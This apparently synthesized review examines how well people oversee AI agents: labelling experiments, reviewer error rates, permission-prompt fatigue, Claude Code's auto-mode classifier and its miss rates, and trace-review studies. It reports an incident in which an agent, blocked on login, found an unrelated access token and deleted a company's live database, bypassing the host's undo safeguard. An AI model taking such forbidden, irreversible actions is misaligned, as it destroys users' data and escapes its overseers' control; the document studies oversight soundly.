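| Asked for another review, with a reward at stake | 46% | +3 | 50% | +22 |
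| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −2 | 51% | −9 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 |

In these firms, calling the documents' author an AI employee lowered managers' F1 score by 7 points from a base of 44. The abstract reports this as a 16% fall in "error catching". The hit rate fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. Requests for further review rose by 22 points, or 44%. When managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents, they gave fewer to themselves and more to the AI.

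As an explanation, Wiles says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but might come to believe Steve had made it if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve. According to the paper, the label should matter only where the organisation has made it believable, which would explain why other managers ignored it.

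The experiment cannot show exactly why some managers missed more errors. It recorded which errors people flagged, but the paper reports no measure of how closely they read. Those who missed more may have skimmed, or they may have read every line and accepted odd figures as correct. Their precision fell, which suggests that they checked less well and had not just become more reluctant to object. Greater reluctance should have raised precision, because they would have flagged only the most obvious errors.

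### How far to trust the subgroup

The paper does not report how many of the experiment's 713 participants were in this subgroup of managers. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, there were about 165, or 55 for each story, which is a small sample for an effect of this size.

The evidence is also stronger for some outcomes than others. The key test is whether the label's effect differed between managers with and without agents on the chart. For F1, the difference was 8.4 points, with a standard error of 3.9 and a 95% interval from about 1 to 16 points. For requests for further review, the p-value is about 0.004, which is fairly convincing. The shift of blame to the AI gets the most attention in discussions of the study but has the weakest statistical support, since the results for the two responsibility measures are significant only at the 10% level.

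Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance, so it matters whether they chose this one in advance. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but does not mention the organisational chart. Heil reports in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, that this was not the primary split the researchers had registered. But they had a reason to expect the effect in this subgroup, and they asked about the chart before anyone saw the documents.

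The researchers didn't randomly assign firms to put agents on their charts. Firms that did so were larger, and their managers in the study were more junior and keener on AI. The researchers also split the sample by daily AI use, company size and whether the firm was in the technology industry, but none of these splits produced the same pattern. This makes the simplest alternative explanations less likely but doesn't rule out others. For example, firms with agents on their charts may also have a technical team that usually finds and fixes the agents' mistakes.

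The comparison with the human employee group, which the March draft presents as a further check, adds no independent evidence. It is the same regression with a different reference group, and it returns exactly the same coefficients for the subgroup difference. In firms with agents on the chart, managers' hit rate was an estimated 5 points higher on human Alex's drafts than on the AI tool's. If that estimate is right, delegating does not always make people in these firms check less.

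The draft is marked preliminary, and its subtitle has since changed at least twice. HCAMag reports the drop as about 16% in a July version, and Heil reports it as 17% in the version current in November. The main findings have stayed the same.

### Passing the work on

The details of the experiment make the rise in requests for further review look more reasonable than buck-passing, which is how it first appears and how Wiles describes it. When managers were first asked, with nothing at stake, 98% of the comparison group wanted another reviewer. The researchers then attached a reward. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under those terms, only 45% of the comparison group asked for one.

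Most managers caught fewer than half of the planted errors, so asking for help was usually the right choice. In firms with agents on the organization chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of managers who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points. Part of this increase is automatic, because people who catch fewer errors need help more often, but those managers did ask for it.

Whether the second review would make up for the weaker first one is unknown, because the experiment stopped before it took place. A rough calculation shows that it could. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of whatever the first one missed:

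| | First reviewer catches | Share sent to a second reviewer | Second reviewer adds | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 37% | 50% | 12% | 49% |
| AI employee | 30% | 72% | 19% | 49% |

The totals are the same, though the second route takes more of other people's time. The calculation is optimistic, since errors that one person misses are often hard for the next person to catch too. It also assumes that the second reviewer checks carefully. Someone who knows that a manager has already checked the document may be less careful, and then each would be relying on the other.

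Managers who feel less responsible may also misjudge how responsible others will hold them. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that when an employee works with AI and the outcome is harmful or disputed, people can hold the employee mainly responsible. A manager who checks less because mistakes seem to be ALEX-3's could therefore still be blamed for them.

### What the press made of it

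Much of the public discussion left out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. A second BCG notice, *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), repeats the figure. In the March draft, the difference across all managers was below 1% of the hit rate. The 18% figure is close to the subgroup's results, so it probably describes that group of perhaps 165 people rather than all 1,200.

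Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* repeats the claim that managers are 16% worse at spotting AI agents' mistakes, without saying which managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, likewise presents the drop in errors caught as the result for everyone in the AI employee group. The article also claims that the label used in the experiment increased worry about being replaced. In the draft, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity, and the link with worry is a correlation from the survey.

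The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, reprinted from The New York Times, correctly reports that the stated source generally made little difference and that the effect appeared in firms with agents on their org charts. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* also reports both points correctly, but describes the 16% as a fall in "monitoring intensity", which the researchers did not measure.

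A firm that mistakenly believes the 18% figure might rename its agents and expect its reviewers to catch many more errors, but the experiment gives most firms no reason to expect any improvement. The larger problem is that managers missed 59% of the errors when they believed a plain tool had written the drafts.

### Finding errors when no AI is involved

Reviewers also miss many errors in work that AI didn't produce. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 information systems students inspected a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

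The students' 63% and the managers' 41% come from different documents with different errors, so they don't show that students are better reviewers. Both groups knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and both still missed a large share.

A second reviewer helps a good deal, but less than the reviewers' individual hit rates would suggest. If three people each find 63% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. Panko's groups fell well short of that. The members probably tended to miss the same errors, though some groups may also have talked themselves out of a correct finding.

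In *Preventing human error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace compared three ways of entering and checking data. They randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of the methods and had them enter 30 data sheets. Some typed the data once. Others typed it and then compared the screen with the sheet by eye. The rest typed everything twice, and the computer flagged any differences for them to resolve.

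Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Only 0.06% of the errors were blanks or values outside the permitted range, so hardly any would have looked wrong on their own, and an automatic test for impossible values would have missed nearly all of them.

These students were checking their own typing, and people may be worse at spotting their own mistakes than a stranger's. Even so, the result suggests that a clerk who checks a draft payment against an invoice by eye may miss errors. People who have just read one number tend to see the same number on the next page. Double entry avoids this because the person enters the number again independently and the computer compares the two entries.

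An office could use the same method for the few fields where an error would be expensive. Before a payment to a new bank account, the clerk could type the account number from the supplier's letter without seeing the agent's version, and the software would hold the payment if the two differed. Doing this for every field of every invoice would take too long. The check also catches only copying errors, since the two numbers would still match if the letter itself were fraudulent.

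### Better advice, less attention

Wiles and colleagues kept the work the same and changed its supposed author. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) instead varied the quality of the AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest received recommendations from either a better or a worse system.

Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and more often simply took the candidate the AI recommended. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and learned to use its advice better during the task. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

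Dell'Acqua explains this apparent complacency in economic terms. Checking takes effort, and the better the AI, the less a person gains by doing it. A recruiter who expects the AI to be right most of the time may sensibly save the effort, at least if somebody else bears the consequences of a bad hire. On this account, people pay less attention because of their incentives, and telling them to concentrate would do little to change that.

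The experiment compared two fallible systems, and the recruiters' loss of attention when using the better one happened to outweigh its advantage in quality. This does not mean that offices should buy worse agents. The danger is greatest when an agent is good enough that people trust it but still makes mistakes that matter.

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025) found more encouraging results among accountants who used generative AI in their ordinary work. The study combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported more clients each week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work, including quality checks. Firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers.

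None of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers caught. Closing the books faster could even be a bad sign if people had stopped checking the entries. The firms and accountants also chose whether to use AI, so the better-organised ones may have adopted it first. The more detailed ledgers suggest that people did not save time by working less carefully, but a detailed ledger can still contain wrong entries.

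The most useful finding for supervision is that experienced accountants used the AI's confidence scores to decide where to focus their attention. The software attached a score to its suggestions, and the accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low.

Experience therefore appears to have helped the accountants but made the recruiters more vulnerable to the better AI. This may be because the accountants had a separate signal for each item. A recruiter who knows only that a system is generally good has little reason to look harder at one application than another. But the studies differ in many other ways, and no one has tested this explanation by giving both professions the same signals.

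Confidence scores are also limited because they direct people only to errors in drafts that the system scores low. The invoice agent that fills a gap with a plausible number may give it a high score, and a clerk who checks only low-scoring drafts would never open that one. An office could find out how often this happens by also having someone check a random sample of the high-scoring drafts.

### When a person and an AI do better together

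Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covers 106 experiments from studies published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI each performed alone and how well they performed together, so the researchers could compare the combination with whichever did better alone.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by 0.64. An office that compares clerks with and without an agent may therefore see a large improvement and never discover that the agent would have made fewer mistakes by itself.

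The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI did, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

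Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whether to trust the AI or themselves. The bird experts could tell which of the AI's answers were doubtful. People who can barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones have no good basis for overruling a system that can tell them apart.

Combinations also showed a loss in tasks where people chose between options, as a reviewer does at an approval screen. In tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, they showed an average gain, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

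These experiments used older systems, nearly all of which gave advice on one decision at a time. Newer agents are better at many office tasks, so a person's changes would do harm in more of those tasks. However, a clerk may still judge better than the agent when a decision depends on knowing a particular supplier.

A reviewer can catch most of an agent's errors and still leave more errors than there were before. In the earlier example, the clerk caught 12 of 20 wrong drafts and objected to 24 of the 480 correct ones. If the clerk's answer replaced the agent's after every objection, and the clerk corrected the 12 but spoiled the 24, the number of wrong payments would rise from 20 to 32.

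But the clerk's objection only holds the payment until someone checks it again. If that second check is sound, the 24 correct payments go out a little late and the number of wrong ones falls to 8. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis scored the person's final answer, with no second check. A clerk who would add errors by overwriting the agent's figures directly can therefore still reduce them by sending doubtful figures back for checking.

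## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

The managers and recruiters in those experiments judged finished documents. Programmers who use a coding agent, which writes and tests software on their own computer, have usually had to judge each action before it took effect. They may do this dozens or hundreds of times a day, in the middle of other work.

### How a permission prompt works

A language model can't run a command by itself. It requests an action, such as changing a file or running a shell command, and the program around the model carries it out. A permission prompt is a pause between these two steps. If none of the program's rules allows the action, the program shows it to the user, who can approve it once, approve it and stop the program from asking about similar ones, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent has to try something else or ask what the user wants.

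Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users had to approve every file change and every shell command. The company considered this safe but inconvenient, because users could not start a large job and walk away.

Permission prompts became the standard safeguard for good reasons. They appear before any damage is done, and they work whether the agent has misread its instructions or is following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection). They also show the command itself, which is better evidence than the agent's summary. A prompt nearly guarantees the first and last of the four chances to stop an error, because the command is on the screen and nothing happens until the user answers. The other two depend on whether the user reads the command and recognises the danger.

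### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when they approve a coding agent's actions one at a time. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

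Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
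| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added very little as a second check on the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem, because testers approved about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session. If they had kept up their early refusal rate throughout, total refusals would have risen from 143 to about 179.

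Differences between the groups may also explain part of the decline. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. People who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, and the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose the moment for the swap.

### How much the tester study proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The same article reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, so the company had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval. But Willison notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent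 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, because a destructive command could erase only a practice project. Some may have noticed such a command and approved it anyway. The study counts them as having missed it, and can't distinguish them from testers who never read the command or didn't understand what it would do. People protecting their own files would probably refuse such commands more often.

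The study's task was also easier than real work because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the command was plainly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their hit rate could reflect difficulty telling dangerous commands from safe ones, reluctance to refuse, or both. A clearer explanation of each command would help people who don't recognise a dangerous one, but not people who recognise it and approve it anyway to avoid interrupting the work.

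The result can't be applied directly to office staff. The testers were taking part in a coding study, and most could presumably read a shell command better than an accounts clerk can. Given the same prompts, the clerk would probably do worse. But a clerk's own agent would ask for approval to do things the clerk understands well, such as paying a supplier or emailing a customer, so the clerk should recognise more of the errors.

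In both situations, requests interrupt other work, look alike, and are nearly always harmless. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that competing work makes failures easier to miss, and the managers who found 41% of the planted errors had no other work to do. A clerk answering prompts between phone calls could well do worse than those managers, but the testers' 13.6% can't be used to estimate how much worse.

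### Habituation to security warnings

The decline over a session resembles what researchers have found with security warnings on browsers and phones. People respond less to a stimulus the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The prevalence effect could also reduce refusals, since each harmless prompt leads people to expect fewer dangerous ones.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment close in design to the tester study. Participants repeatedly dismissed the same pop-up box, and then the text in one part of it changed. With an ordinary box, the share who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. The testers' refusals fell by a similar ratio.

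The researchers also tried ways to hold people's attention. When people had to wait before dismissing the box, more of them responded to the change, but repetition still reduced the number. When they had to do something with the text itself, repetition had no significant effect. A clerk should therefore be less likely to approve a payment out of habit if the prompt requires typing the amount than if it greys out the button for five seconds. Typing the amount would take longer, though, so an office could require it for only a few actions.

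Habituation builds up over days as well as within a session. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings shown when people install phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

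People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were a third for Firefox and 70% for Chrome.

The gap between the browsers suggests that design makes a large difference. The gap between types of warning probably depends partly on how often they are right, since a certificate warning may only mean that a harmless site has let its certificate expire. Permission prompts are more like certificate warnings in this respect. A user who has approved 200 of them without harm has learned, correctly, that the next one is very likely to be safe.

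### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Either approval fatigue (approving requests by habit without examining them) or careful review of an agent that seldom does anything wrong would produce a high rate.

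Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only those 5, approves 995, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 1,000, a difference of half a percentage point. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, more than either of these reviewers, perhaps because they often want the work done another way. Researchers can't tell from the approval rate whether those 30 include the 5 dangerous commands. They have to plant a dangerous command to find out, as they did in the tester study.

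Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%, and this earlier figure has the same limitation. Users may have become less careful by August, but the agent may also have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

People's settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off the permission checks entirely or turned off prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. So an office that requires staff to approve every action may find that they have turned the prompts off.

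Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language before the agent does it, whereas a command is one step whose meaning may depend on twenty earlier ones. The invoice clerk, for example, could approve a sentence such as "match all March invoices and pay any within 2% of the purchase order", or approve each file that the agent opens. The clerk can see at once that 2% is too generous for the printing firm, but has little basis for judging the files.

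This suggests that people give more useful answers when they review decisions they care about. But users can reject a plan without finding an error in it. Plans probably deserve rejection more often than commands do, because there are many reasonable ways to do a job and the user may prefer a different one. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one. Experiments on reviewing plans test more directly whether people notice errors in them.

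Plan approval also can't replace all later checks, because an agent may depart from a sound plan when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and the plan won't cover what it does then.

### Letting software review the actions

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which lets the classifier handle most approvals. According to Anthropic's description in March, actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project don't need a classifier check. The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway its decision. A human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation as well as the request.

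The check has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and can reverse the decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
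|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more bad actions through, the same trade-off the clerk faced at month end. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

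Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people answering a stream of routine prompts. Someone inspecting one important change may do much better. Outside testers have also found failures in the classifier.

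Software that filters the actions first could make human review more worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If a person has to approve them all, only one prompt in 500 involves a dangerous action. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about three in ten of the actions it blocked would be dangerous. If a person reviewed only those, habit would be much less of a problem. The other three dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

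When auto mode blocks an action, the agent typically looks for a safer route by itself, although it sometimes asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. Users then have to start paying attention in a session that is already going badly, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described had to take over when the automation failed.

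Evidence from real work also favours the classifier, but it is weaker than the evidence from the tester study. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at level 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level the company tested.

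These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Anthropic does not give the rates at which its safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. If, hypothetically, they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, there would be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which would reverse the result. People also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems.

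The grading may also be unreliable, because the grader had to judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action, the question the classifier most often got wrong. If both models mistake the same vague remarks for consent, the grader will miss some of the harm that the classifier allowed. People could grade a sample without knowing which mode each session had used, which would help show whether this happened.

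### From programmers to office users

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It had been the default in Claude Code on those plans since August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. The October change matters more for office workers because Anthropic had recently combined Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with its ordinary chat product (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). People who have never opened a command shell can therefore give Claude a task and have software approve most of the steps.

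The published test results, however, are for Claude Code. The 89% block rate comes from dangerous commands in a coding environment, and the false-alarm rate comes from the work of Anthropic's own employees. Neither rate measures how well the check works on supplier emails or payment systems.

The check also looks for different problems from those the clerk looks for. Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension, whose Cowork side panel also approves actions automatically by default, lists data leaks and prompt injections as examples of what Claude checks for. If the agent pays a known supplier £5,400 instead of £4,500, through the usual system and for a task the clerk assigned, the mistake is neither of these. A safety check could properly approve the payment even though the office would lose £900.

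So automatic review may relieve the clerk of many approvals that people do badly, but the clerk still has to check the figures. Offices could easily confuse the two jobs, because an action that passes a safety check may look as though someone has checked its content. Fewer prompts should help if they give the clerk more time to compare invoices with purchase orders, but more wrong amounts will get through if the clerk assumes the lack of prompts means everything is in order.

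### A deletion without a prompt

Approval also protects only against actions that trigger a request. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login details.

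The agent searched for another way in and found an access token, a digital key, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave full control over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database on that volume, along with the recent backups.

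Crane is an experienced developer and was at the computer at the time. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane realised something was wrong only when text messages arrived saying that systems were going down. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the lost data had been recovered (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*).

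Crane says there was no confirmation step between the request and the deletion. The post doesn't say which approval setting Cursor was in, so the missing prompt may have resulted from a setting someone at PocketOS chose earlier. The project had written rules against destructive actions. The agent later wrote that it had guessed and broken every principle it was given. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training and the conversation, without truly understanding what it did. The agent's statement is therefore weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

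Railway already had a safeguard for this situation, but the agent took a route that bypassed it. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once and could not be undone. An accounts department could have the same gap if its agent needs approval on the payment screen but can also access a saved bank password.

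Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or typing the volume's name. The pop-up experiment gives some support for typing the name, because people kept noticing changes if they had to do something with the text. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. The delay protects customers even if nobody reads a prompt, as long as someone notices the loss in time. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

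A delay would work equally well for many payments, which could wait until the next morning in case a supplier or colleague spots a mistake. A delay is less useful for a small overpayment that nobody would notice overnight.

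## Checking and steering agents that use a computer

People will notice a small overpayment only if they check the finished work. Computer-use agents, which read a screen, click and type like a person, usually leave a trace that people can check, with screenshots and a short explanation of each step. If people could find an agent's mistakes from the trace, a clerk could hand over a task, do something else and check the result later. Otherwise the clerk would have to watch the agent work, or prevent its errors before it starts.

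### A pizza order and an aquarium visit

Users of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research, can edit its plan and take over the browser at any point, and must approve any action that can't be undone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find the agent's errors. Each study had only twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Ordinary office workers might well find fewer errors.

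In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The table excludes attempts that timed out or had technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a cookery site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often people missed errors. Some people noticed an error but couldn't fix it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

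The pizza task had one failure. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

This error was visible, because the browser was open beside the log, and recognising it required only counting to three. Supervision failed at the second of the four chances, checking, because the participant checked the agent's account of the cart instead of the cart itself.

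### Why a reasonable process misleads

A log that lists finding the menu, choosing a pizza and adding two side dishes describes a sensible way to fill an order, but it would read the same if one click had failed to register. Likewise, "opened the invoice, opened the purchase order, compared the amounts, drafted the payment" fits both a correct payment of £4,500 and a wrong payment of £5,400, so even a careful clerk cannot tell from the log which one the agent drafted.

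Reading a list of the agent's steps can reveal errors of method. For example, if the agent compared March's invoice with February's order, a clerk who knows the routine should notice. But when the steps are right, the list reveals little about whether the agent carried each one out correctly.

People in the second Magentic-UI study made this mistake repeatedly. When they accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant said they would have done the task in a similar way. Others were reassured because the agent showed supporting evidence, though some had not looked at all of it.

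That study compared three ways of summarising a long trace. Its twelve participants saw finished answers and had to decide whether each was correct, and they could consult the full trace. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

| Display | What it emphasises | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
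| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | Requirements the answer must meet, and assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The specification display did best, and the flowchart, which focuses most on process, did worst. This fits the explanation above, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so each display differs from the next by only three judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. People using the specification took longest and went back to the full trace more often, so extra checking may also have helped.

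Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. An agent pricing a museum membership might assume that the member will bring no guests, and a user who plans to bring some can quickly spot the mistake in the list. An ordinary trace records what the agent did, so an unstated assumption is easy to overlook. In the first study, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the aquarium's prices. One happened to be watching when the agent made the assumption, and the other noticed because Magentic-UI had asked about it.

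### Faster reviews, with the same number of misses

For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features in one interface. It listed requirements and assumptions, and clicking one took the reader to the relevant highlighted passage or screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this interface and others with an ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

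The researchers published averages and percentages, from which the counts in this table follow.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
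| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch a single additional error. Its small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Accuracy rose by 0.18, which they do not consider meaningful. The time people took to find an error fell by 0.65, a medium-sized effect, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.54 to a rise of 0.12, so there may have been no effect. The 0.65 figure also covers only errors that people found. Across all answers, the average time saved was about 12 seconds.

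When people missed an error, their confidence was 0.85 higher with the new interface (interval 0.01 to 1.88). They were also more confident about the errors they missed than about those they caught. This would matter in an office, where a clerk who feels certain will press "approve" instead of asking a colleague to look, as an unsure clerk might.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements may be partly to blame. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met it. The tick only repeated the agent's claim, but it was more convincing because it looked like the result of a separate check.

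Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. Even with this freedom, nearly four minutes per answer and errors in half the answers, all easier conditions than the clerk's, they caught only 54% of the wrong answers. However, the clerk knows the suppliers, while the participants were checking answers to questions they had not asked.

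### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a visible sign of failure makes people check better. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For two, its code had a silent defect: it passed the automatic checks but violated a less obvious requirement. For the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

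Participants readily identified the visible failures, which were hard to ignore because participants had to pass the checks before moving on. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

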